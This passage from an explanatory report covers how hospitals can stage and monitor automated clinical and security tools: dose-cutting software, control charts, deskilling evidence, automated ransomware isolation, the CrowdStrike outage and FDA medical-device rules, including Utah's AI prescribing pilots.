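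As in a silent trial, these measures can mislead when someone prevents the harm that the system predicted. Suppose the invented system cuts the dose for 100 patients, of whom 60 would otherwise have lost kidney function, and the cuts protect 40 of them. The record shows 20 patients with kidney damage, so the system appears to have been right only 20% of the time. A system that was right about only 20 patients, and whose cuts helped none of them, would produce the same record. A model retrained on these data would wrongly learn that patients like the 40 are not at risk.

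A random audit by pharmacists who don't know what the system did avoids part of the problem. Their judgement doesn't depend on what happened to the patient, so a successful cut can't look like a false alarm. But the audit measures only whether the cuts were reasonable.

To measure whether automatic dose cuts help, the hospital needs a comparison group of patients who don't receive them. It could send a random 10% of proposed cuts to a pharmacist, who decides as before. Suppose 35 of 100 such patients lose kidney function, compared with 180 of the 900 (20%) whose doses the system cuts itself. Automatic action would then prevent kidney damage in about 15 of every 100 patients, with a plausible range of 5 to 25. This design is fair to patients only while the pharmacist's decision is still acceptable care.

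The hospital can also switch on the system ward by ward in random order. It can then compare wards that have the system with wards still waiting in the same month, so a winter outbreak or a new national guideline affects both groups. This comparison ends once every ward has the system, and the random 10% becomes the main source of evidence.

### A control chart with numbers

Patient outcomes arrive slowly, so a hospital also needs a faster signal. The share of prescriptions that the system changes is available every week and requires no review. A control chart plots such a figure and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. With 1,000 prescriptions a week and a usual share of 10%, the standard deviation is:

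√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points

The limits are customarily set three standard deviations either side of the average, or at about 7.2% and 12.8%. If a new laboratory method raised the share to 14%, the chart would have about an 85% chance of signaling in the first week. If the share rose to 12%, the chance would be about 20% a week, so the average wait for a signal would be about five weeks.

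A cumulative chart detects small changes sooner. Each week, the hospital takes the share, subtracts 11% (halfway between the usual 10% and the 12% it wants to detect) and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. A normal week lowers the total by about one point, and a week at 12% raises it by one. If the alarm is set at 2.5 points, three weeks at 12% are enough to trigger it.

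Neither chart shows whether the system has become worse. The share also rises if the hospital opens a kidney ward, because more patients then need lower doses. Andersen and colleagues note that such indirect measures are unpredictably related to actual performance. The hospital should therefore respond to a signal by auditing recent cases. During the audit, it can keep the system in approval mode if the system's errors could do serious harm.

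### Triggers for a step back

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* lists repeated overrides, drift, worse results in one group and safety events as reasons to restrict or suspend a system. It also requires every safeguard to have a defined trigger, response and owner. It gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative figures for the dose-lowering system.

| Trigger | Limit | Response |
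|---|---|---|
| Serious harm that the system may have caused | One case | Approval mode for all patients at once |
| Action on an excluded patient | One case | Approval mode for all patients at once |
| Notices unread after 30 minutes | More than 5% in a day | No new actions until staff respond |
| Cuts that staff reverse | More than 8% in a week, compared with a usual 3% | Pharmacist reviews every reversal within two days |
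| Control chart outside its range | One signal | Audit of 100 recent cases |
| Errors in one patient group | Twice the average rate in an audit | Approval mode for that group |
| New software, laboratory method or drug protocol | Any change | Earlier stages for the actions it affects |

The software should make the first three changes itself as soon as someone records the event or the count reaches its limit. The reversal rate needs more care. Its limit gives few false alarms, because with 100 cuts a week and a usual rate of 3%, nine or more reversals would occur by chance about once in five years. But a fall in reversals may only mean that staff have stopped checking, as with a fall in rejections in approval mode, so the hospital should consider the rate alongside the share of unread notices.

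### Loss of skill

Every step back assumes that people can still do the work. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

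The study wasn't randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that different patients, seasonal changes or an existing trend could explain the fall. The investigators told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centres with higher starting rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance alone could produce the same pattern, since a centre that happened to have an unusually good three months would probably do worse in the next three.

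A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
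|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one. The trial was also a weak test of whether they had come to depend on AI, because AI had not improved their results. The less experienced doctors did only 476 examinations in the last phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer.

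The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a whole phase and had time to readjust. The Polish doctors used AI for some patients and not for others during the same months, which is closer to what happens when an automatic system occasionally fails. AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

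In all of these studies, doctors still did every examination themselves. Under bounded automatic action, people stop doing the task, so they could lose more skill, but none of the studies measured this. The evidence is too weak to predict how much skill a hospital's staff will lose, but it is reason enough for a hospital not to assume they will perform as well as they did before the system arrived.

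Pharmacists will rarely get practice from real failures. If the system is down for one day a year and ten pharmacists share the rota, each takes over about once in ten years. The hospital can give them regular practice by having them decide a random share of cases without the system's output, which also supplies the audit. It should record their accuracy and speed, and use those figures rather than the old ones to plan for breakdowns. The fallback state should also be safe for a few hours without any expert decision, as a preset insulin rate usually is, so that nobody has to take over an unfamiliar task within minutes.

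### Why an update sends the system back

An update can cause harm even when it doesn't change the decisions that earlier tests covered. In February 2024, Tandem released a new version of the phone app that works with its insulin pump. MD+DI's *Tandem’s Recalled Insulin Pump App Connected to 224 Injuries* explains that the app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra wireless traffic drained the battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Testing the dosing program on stored data could not have revealed this problem. The first repair didn't fully work, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, and Tandem released another version in August.

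Releasing software to a few users first limits the harm a fault can cause. Version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software, which was faulty, had reached only 63 pumps in February 2025, and the company could telephone every customer. In August it began recalling later versions, which could deliver an unexpected correction dose when paired with one type of sensor. That recall covered 122,958 units, according to a copy of the FDA's record at RegDataLab (2025). A trouble-free trial on 63 users would not have been enough to prevent this, because a fault that affects one user in 1,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing in a group that size.

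A new version can go through the stages faster than the first one did. It can run in monitor-only mode while the old version continues to act. If the two disagree on 2% of 10,000 cases, pharmacists have only 200 to review. The new version then starts in approval mode for the kinds of cases in which the two differ, and it starts on one ward before the rest. Using it on that ward also tests what monitor-only mode can't, such as batteries, alarms and the link to the drug chart.

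How much testing to repeat depends on the change. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* treats any change to a model, its instructions, its knowledge base or its rules as a new version, and calls for developers to identify everything that depends on the changed part before release. A corrected spelling on a screen doesn't need months of silent running. But the phone app must also have seemed less critical than the dosing program, so the hospital should at least repeat the tests of connections, alarms and fallback after every change, including updates that phone or laboratory suppliers make to their own products.

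Sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the new one. Tandem told Mobi users to install the repair for the false motor alarm as soon as possible, and keeping the old software during a long silent trial would have left them at risk. In such cases, a hospital can install the repair immediately and run it in approval mode, or use the fallback state until the tests are complete. It should also have another way to treat patients ready, since a repair can fail, as Tandem's first app repair did.

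## Automated security response on hospital networks

The main threat to hospital networks is ransomware, malicious software that locks computers or files until the victim pays. Security software can respond to an attack without prior approval, but it usually has no data on which machines patients depend on, so it may disconnect equipment that staff are using. If it waits for approval, the attack may spread through the hospital.

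### From network traffic to an action

The software first records which machines communicate, when, and how much data they send. Over days or weeks, it builds a statistical model of each machine's normal behaviour. A CT scanner, for example, might send images to one archive all day and connect to its manufacturer at night. If it tries to log in to 500 other machines, it gets a high anomaly score. The score measures how unusual the behaviour is, not how likely an attack is, because a new program or an engineer's remote session can look just as unusual.

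The software then chooses an action, usually a mild one at first. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a customer of the security company Darktrace. The table shows how the proposed actions became more severe.

| What happened | Action the software proposed |
|---|---|
| A computer downloaded a program from a server that no other device had contacted | Block connections to that server |
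| It contacted the same server again | Block all the computer's outgoing traffic |
| It sent files to 38 other devices with a remote-administration tool | Restrict it to its normal behaviour, then block all outgoing traffic |
| 40 devices began encrypting files | Quarantine the devices completely |

Mistakenly blocking a scanner's connection to one unfamiliar server rarely affects care, because the scanner can still send its images. Isolating the scanner completely stops the images too. In Microsoft Defender, for example, containing a device blocks all communication to and from it.

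Many infusion pumps and patient monitors can't run security software. Microsoft Defender can contain such a device by its network address, so that computers running Defender stop accepting its traffic. A wrongly contained monitor would keep working at the bedside, but the screen at the nurses' station might stop receiving its data.

### Passive mode, human confirmation and automatic action

Darktrace's passive, human confirmation and active modes match the three stages of a rollout. Darktrace also lets customers limit automatic action to certain times, devices or events, so a hospital can keep its pumps at an earlier stage than its office computers.

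Microsoft's customers sort devices into groups and give each group an automation level. Microsoft explains that even the "Semi" level, which sounds like approval mode, allows the product to disrupt an attack without anyone's approval. To prevent this, a hospital has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft recommends for only a few devices. Microsoft correctly warns that exclusions weaken the defence against serious attacks, but its advice is for organisations in general, most of which have no equipment attached to patients.

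Human confirmation fails if nobody responds. In the attack that Heinemeyer describes, the security team didn't act on the software's proposals in time, even though it had plenty of time to approve the first block. The attack took five days, and four of them were quiet. Darktrace (2022) describes a faster attack, in which the software proposed blocking a device's outgoing traffic at 6:36 a.m., the device downloaded the main malware at 6:59, and staff quarantined it at 8:54. A reviewer would have had 23 minutes to approve the block before the download, and probably nobody was at work yet.

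Darktrace published both cases to promote automatic action. The cases show how human approval can fail, but not how often, and they don't include a rate of mistaken isolations. Having someone on call would also have solved the problem, at least for the slower attack.

### Harm from ransomware

The best evidence that ransomware harms patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The working paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compares each attacked hospital with hospitals in the same state but outside its local referral area, because nearby hospitals take in some of its displaced patients.

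Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes final results showing that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, which would raise a death rate of 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. These patients arrived before the attack, so a change in who came to the hospital can't explain the rise.

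*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, about one a month. The true total is probably higher, since Medicare claims leave out most younger patients. These figures measure the harm of whole attacks, but automatic isolation can prevent only the part of that harm it acts in time to stop. Nobody has measured how large that part is in hospitals.

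Attacks also affect hospitals nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports more patients, more ambulances and longer waits at two emergency departments next to an attacked health system. It is less clear whether more patients die at neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cardiac arrest patients there who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% may rest on very few people, since one such survivor among 22 patients would produce it. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals.

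Some attacks do much less damage. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions a day during the 2017 attack, with no significant change in activity across the health service as a whole.

### Harm from a wrong isolation

Much of the harm in a cyberattack comes from lost connections, so research on attacks also suggests what could happen if a security system disconnected the wrong device. Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm from 59 studies and from posts on Reddit. In one post, a staff member described a four-hour delay in the blood test used to diagnose heart attacks. Isolating a laboratory server by mistake could cause the same delay on every ward. Another post alleged that a baby died after staff mistook the mother's heart rate on a monitor for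 the baby's. Nobody has verified the posts, and the collection can't be used to estimate how common each harm is.

Independent evidence on how often security software wrongly isolates hospital equipment is very scarce. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on a hospital network of 100 machines. When the response came two rounds late, the attack's modelled effect on care was 24% larger. But the model includes no harm from disconnecting a machine, so faster isolation can only look better. Its clinical priority rule first isolates the infected machines that matter most to patients, which in a real hospital could mean disconnecting an infusion pump before a clerk's laptop. The paper, most of whose authors work for the security company MediTechSafe, warns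 that its results don't show that isolation is safe.

The result on dividing up the network is more useful. Across 20 simulated networks, having few connections between sections reduced the modelled effect on care by about 30%. That figure depends on invented inputs, but dividing the network limits an attack without requiring an automatic decision about a machine in use.

A hospital can estimate how many false alarms to expect. If it has 3,000 connected machines and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them each day, it will get about 110 false alarms a year. If there are also ten real infections a year and the software catches them all, about 8% of its alarms are true. That is above the 5% action threshold for isolating the clerk's laptop, but far below the 91% threshold for the laboratory server. If 300 of the machines are pumps, monitors and ventilators, and the software isolates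 every machine it flags, it would wrongly isolate about 11 of them a year.

### A plan for each class of equipment

The table shows a possible end point for a rollout. Every class starts in passive mode and advances separately.

| Equipment | Automatic actions | Actions that need approval | Clinical sign-off on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | Block a connection, isolate the computer | Isolate the last working computer in a department | Manager of each department |
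| Scanners and image archive | Block unfamiliar outside connections | Isolate a scanner or the archive | Head of radiology |
| Record and laboratory servers | Block unfamiliar outside connections | Everything else | Medical director and head of the laboratory |
| Pumps, monitors and ventilators | None | Every action, after staff at the bedside confirm that the patient is safe | Head of intensive care and clinical engineers |

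Automatic action should also start at different hours on office computers and scanners. On office computers, it can start on nights and weekends, when few people use them and few security staff are there to approve anything. For scanners, daytime is the safer start because radiographers can send patients to a second scanner if a mistaken block stops the first one working. At night the hospital may have only one scanner in use, for emergencies such as strokes.

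A limit on the total number of isolations would prevent faulty software from shutting down the hospital, but it would also stop the software during a large attack, when 40 machines might need isolating at once. Keeping one computer in each department connected until a person decides otherwise avoids most of this problem. If that computer is clearly infected, staff can isolate it and work on paper.

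To get approval to isolate a suspect ventilator or pump, the security technician telephones the ward. A nurse moves the patient to a spare device, and the technician then isolates the suspect one. If nobody answers within five minutes, the technician can block traffic between intensive care and the rest of the hospital while leaving the unit's devices able to communicate with each other. Staff have to check in advance that the unit can work this way. Patel and colleagues similarly recommend listing beforehand which connections the security team can block at once and which need clinical coordination, and preparing alternative sources of information and manual procedures for each.

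Because real infections are rare, it is hard to tell whether the software meets the advancement criterion. In the example above, six months would produce about 60 alarms, five of them true. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%, so the hospital couldn't be sure that the share exceeded the 5% needed for a laptop. Security testers can add cases by simulating attacks to measure how many the software catches and how quickly, while monitor-only operation measures the false alarms.

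Even a perfect record wouldn't justify automatically isolating life-supporting equipment. Software that watched 300 such machines for six months without a false alarm could still wrongly isolate about six of them each year.

### What to test locally

The plan works only if the software assigns each machine to the right class. Staff can check this by walking through a ward, listing everything connected to the network and comparing the list with the software's inventory. If the inventory shows a rented ventilator as an ordinary computer, the software could isolate it automatically. Excluding equipment by network address can also fail, because a monitor that moves to a different ward and gets a new address may no longer be covered.

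The passive period should include quiet and busy times. A model that learned normal traffic in August may treat a winter surge or a major accident as an anomaly. The hospital should also keep the software in passive mode through a monthly backup and a supplier's maintenance visit, since engineers, like attackers, use remote-administration tools. The hospital's own security scans can also look suspicious. In Heinemeyer's case, one sign of the attack was 160,000 failed connections inside the network, and a legitimate scan may also attempt thousands of connections.

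Engineers can test how equipment behaves when it loses its connection by disconnecting a spare device of each model while it is attached to a patient simulator. A pump should continue at the set rate and sound its own alarms. A monitor should still sound its alarm at the bedside, and the nurses' station should show that the connection is lost instead of displaying the last heart rate. A scanner should store its images and later send them to the right patient's record. If a model fails the test, the hospital has to find a workaround before anyone isolates any in use.

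Restoration time affects the decision to automate. If the clerk loses four hours to a wrong isolation instead of one, the harm in the threshold formula rises from 1 to 4, and the threshold rises from 5% to 17%. With 8% of alarms true, automatic isolation would then do more harm than good. The hospital should time restoration at night, from the ward's call until the machine works again, and keep the instructions on paper in case the network is down.

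### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A faulty update to security software can disrupt hospitals even when there is no attack and the software isolates nothing. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company released new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 for Windows computers running Falcon, its security software for large organisations. The computers that installed the rules crashed, and staff had to repair each one by hand.

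CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rule format, which had 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value and the tests passed. One of the July rules required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked rules before release was built for 21 values, so it approved the update. CrowdStrike's AI models were not involved.

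CrowdStrike had tested the format of the new rules, but it released them to everyone at once. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the public internet connections of hospitals that use Epic's health records. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of 1,098 affected services, 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services with reported recovery times were back within six hours, but 8% took more than 48.

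Ordinary faults probably account for little of this, because connections to the record systems failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks. However, scans from outside can't show whether staff worked around a failure, and the study didn't measure patient outcomes.

CrowdStrike also describes a staged release process in its August 2024 report. New rules go first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones. The company waits at each step to collect data, and can withdraw the rules if it finds a problem. Customers can choose where and when to install them. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how well the process works.

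A hospital can use that control to update office computers first and workstations in intensive care last. The July fault caused crashes soon after installation, so waiting an hour or two between groups would probably have revealed it. Much longer delays would leave the last group without protection against the newest attacks.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a hospital's ventilation, fire controls and door locks. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners in five other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active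 control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

This is more cautious than Microsoft's recommendation of full automation for its security product. The two conflict, for example, when security software can isolate a ventilation controller. A hospital can largely follow both by letting the software isolate office computers automatically and requiring human approval before it isolates building controls.

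The agencies want operators to test the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then in realistic trials with real hardware, and only then on working systems. Operators should also know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of true ones. They should set limits at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, which would let investigators tell whether a person or the software had disconnected a wrongly isolated machine.

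Darktrace and several other security vendors contributed to the guidance. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves plenty of time for a person to decide. Ransomware may leave only minutes, and the guidance doesn't specify how many mistaken isolations are acceptable in exchange for a faster response.

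## When such a tool counts as a medical device

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends more on its intended use than on how much harm it could do. Security software that can disconnect a ventilator usually isn't a medical device, but an app that calculates a patient's insulin dose is.

### Intended use in American law

In the United States, a product is a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes this part of the definition. The definition also covers products meant to affect the structure or function of the body, along with parts and accessories, and software can meet it without physical contact with a patient.

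The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, sales talks and design as well as its label. A "not for medical use" notice wouldn't protect a company whose sales staff show doctors how to diagnose pneumonia with the product. But if doctors use an authorised device for some other purpose, the maker's knowledge of this isn't enough by itself to change the intended use.

In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists them as administrative support, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, moving or displaying data, and some clinical decision support. The exclusions apply to functions, not whole products, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

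### The four criteria for decision support

The exclusion for decision support is the one that matters most to a tool that starts by giving advice. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a signal or pattern from a monitoring system.
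2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

ChestLink analyses X-rays, so it fails the first criterion at every stage of a rollout. The invented dose-lowering system is a better test because it uses blood results from the patient's record. The table applies the criteria to three versions of the system.

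| Criterion | Advises a pharmacist | Sends an urgent alarm | Lowers the dose itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Passes | Passes | Doubtful, because it also changes an order |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Passes if it lists options | Fails | Fails |
| 4. The professional can review the basis | Passes if the screen gives the reasons and there is time to read them | Fails | Fails |
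| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

In the FDA's examples, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, with the guideline and the patient's matching data, is not a device, but software that detects sepsis or a stroke and alerts staff is. The second description seems to fit alarms such as Epic's. The version that changes the dose on its own is more clearly a device, because it replaces the pharmacist's judgement and nobody reviews the basis for the change beforehand.

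Even the advisory version could fail the first criterion if it used more frequent tests. The FDA does not treat software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids as a device. But troponin tests show heart damage, and the FDA counts repeated tests over 24 hours as a pattern, so software that uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and continuous monitoring, and gives no number at which a pattern begins.

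The fourth criterion is hard for an opaque model to meet. One of the FDA's examples is software that gives doctors a list of follow-up options after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and it isn't for urgent decisions. It is still a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the test cases were separate from the training cases, or what most influenced the result.

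Requiring human approval therefore doesn't keep a tool outside device law. If the dose-lowering system proposes one exact dose for the pharmacist to accept, the system fails the third criterion, because recommending a specific treatment goes beyond supporting the pharmacist's decision. A tool can also become a device during a rollout without any change to the model. The maker might sell the advisory version without FDA authorisation, then need authorisation before a hospital lets the same software act on its own.

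### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. The agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI, although the document mentions AI only in passing.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list, or a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA still thinks that a specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw that discretion later.

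The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products.

| Subject | FDA doesn't intend to enforce | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Risk of future events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | One recommended course of care for chronic pain | A course of care for acute pain after an injury |
| Lung transplant | Risk of death within 90 days or a year, for planning | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
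| Radiology report | Summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | The same, but the software also analyses the image |

The policy is less useful than it first appears. A patient with failing kidneys might need a lower dose, a longer gap between doses or a different drug, so a tool that proposed only one of these would still be a device. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

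The other change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. The new guidance removed most of that wording from it. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* interprets this as widening the exemption, but Covington and Hardian Health disagree because the FDA moved the restriction to the fourth criterion. The 6 January version also left one mention of urgency under the third criterion, which The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) suggested might be an oversight.

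It probably was, since the FDA deleted the reference when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. But under the revised text, software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The examples also still list urgency as a reason for failing "Criterion 3 or 4". Covington and Hardian Health therefore have the better reading. The leniency for single recommendations doesn't apply to a sepsis alarm either, since software must meet the fourth criterion to qualify for it.

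The FDA treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as urgent but not one for the next 90 days, and it doesn't say where between them urgency begins. It also describes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, although a doctor might have days to respond.

The guidance isn't binding, and the statute doesn't mention urgency, so a company could contest the FDA's view in court. The policy could also change again. Health Law Advisor notes that the FDA loosened some of the positions it had formally defended only a year earlier in rejecting a petition against the 2022 guidance. A hospital planning a rollout over several years shouldn't assume that enforcement discretion will last that long.

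### Healthcare-adjacent tools

Administrative and lifestyle software is outside device law because Congress excluded it. Ordinary network security and building controls are also outside it, because they have no medical purpose and so don't meet the definition of a device. The table gives examples of functions or claims that would probably make these products medical devices.

| Tool | Why it usually isn't a device | What would make it one |
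|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, stock control | Excluded as administrative support | Ranks patients by their risk of getting worse |
| Network security | No medical purpose | Comes as a component of an infusion pump |
| Building controls | No medical purpose | Maker claims that it protects patients with weak immune systems |
| Ambulance dispatch | Sends the nearest vehicle, a matter of logistics | Detects cardiac arrest from the caller's words |
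| Fitness tracker | Excluded as encouraging a healthy lifestyle | Claims to detect or manage a disease |

The claim about building controls is realistic, because the FDA already regulates air cleaners sold for medical purposes. The exclusion for administrative software is also narrower than it may seem. It covers software that predicts how many beds a hospital will need next week, but software that predicts which patient is likely to need intensive care tonight is making a clinical prediction about an individual.

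The FDA loosened its policy on wellness products on the same day as its policy on decision support. It had earlier sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter, arguing that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new policy, a non-invasive wristband may show blood pressure if the maker intends it solely for wellness. The wristband must not guide treatment or replace an authorised device, and figures that resemble clinical ones must be validated. The National Law Review lists what brings a product back under device law, including references to specific diseases, claims of clinical accuracy and alarms that call for specific medical action.

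The boundary is awkward to apply in practice. The policy lets the wristband tell its wearer that seeing a professional could help, but not that the reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger also found the policy inconsistent about clinical values, because one part permits them if the maker has validated them and another rules out clinical thresholds. Intended use also matters for software that receives the readings. Hospital software that uses daily readings from the same wristband to predict heart failure admissions is a device.

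Because security software isn't a medical device, the FDA doesn't check it before a hospital lets it isolate machines from the network. The hospital's own tests are the main protection for patients, even though isolating a ventilator could do more harm than many functions the FDA does regulate.

### Who answers when a non-device tool disables a device

Suppose security software wrongly isolates a patient monitor, so the nurses' station loses its signal and a patient dies of a cardiac arrest that nobody noticed. If a device may have contributed to a death, an American hospital has ten working days to report it to the FDA and the device's maker. The maker then has to look into the complaint. The security company has no such duty, so the FDA could receive a report about a monitor that worked as designed and nothing from the company whose software cut it off. The hospital should therefore name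 the software in its report.

Compensation is a separate question that depends on general law and contracts. The patient's family would probably sue the hospital, which could recover from the security company only what their contract and local law allow. In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software sold after 9 December 2026 as a product, so an injured person can claim directly against the maker of defective security software without proving negligence. But if the software did what the hospital had configured it to do, the family may not be able to show a defect. A hospital that turns on automatic isolation therefore takes on much of the responsibility for it.

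### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah's pilots are the hardest case because American states license doctors while the federal government regulates devices. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that the state made exceptions for Doctronic to its own rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. Utah can't waive federal device law. The Next Web (2026) notes that the state's contract doesn't require the FDA's agreement before the system expands.

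Doctronic's software appears to be a medical device under the FDA's guidance. The exclusion for decision support covers only tools for health professionals, and the FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The company has a stronger case for exclusion while a physician approves every renewal, because the software is then making a recommendation to a professional. It can no longer make that case once renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

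*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that also concludes from the guidance that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". Doctronic and Utah reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) accepts this view and argues that leaving the company alone benefits patients.

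The practice-of-medicine argument is weak. The federal statute protects a health practitioner's freedom to use legally marketed devices as they see fit, but it doesn't make software a practitioner. Utah can decide that prescription renewals don't need a doctor's signature, but the software would still have a medical purpose under federal law. Patient benefit is a reason for the FDA to authorise a product or for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't affect whether the product is a device.

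Bressman makes a better case for treating such software differently. Device rules suit a program with one measurable task, such as reading a CT scan, but a chatbot that interprets tests, adjusts drugs and gives advice works more like a clinician. Bressman would license such systems against national standards of competence and continue to monitor them. That would need new law. Congress has considered a bill that would let AI prescribe drugs if a state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product, which suggests that the current legal position is unsettled at best. The bill also addresses a second problem, which is that both federal and state law limit prescribing to licensed practitioners.

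The FDA has not announced whether it considers Doctronic's software a medical device. In July 2026 a spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the FDA has created a fast track for digital health products, including chatbots.

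The law firm Steptoe reports that the FDA has since cleared its first patient-facing product with a language model. If so, the clearance is a weak precedent for Doctronic, because it depended on keeping the model out of the decision.

According to the journal article, nothing will happen to Doctronic unless the FDA acts. Patients can't enforce the device law themselves. But the FDA's silence doesn't protect the company permanently, because a later administration could view the same software differently. The question also extends beyond Utah. The Associated Press reports that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

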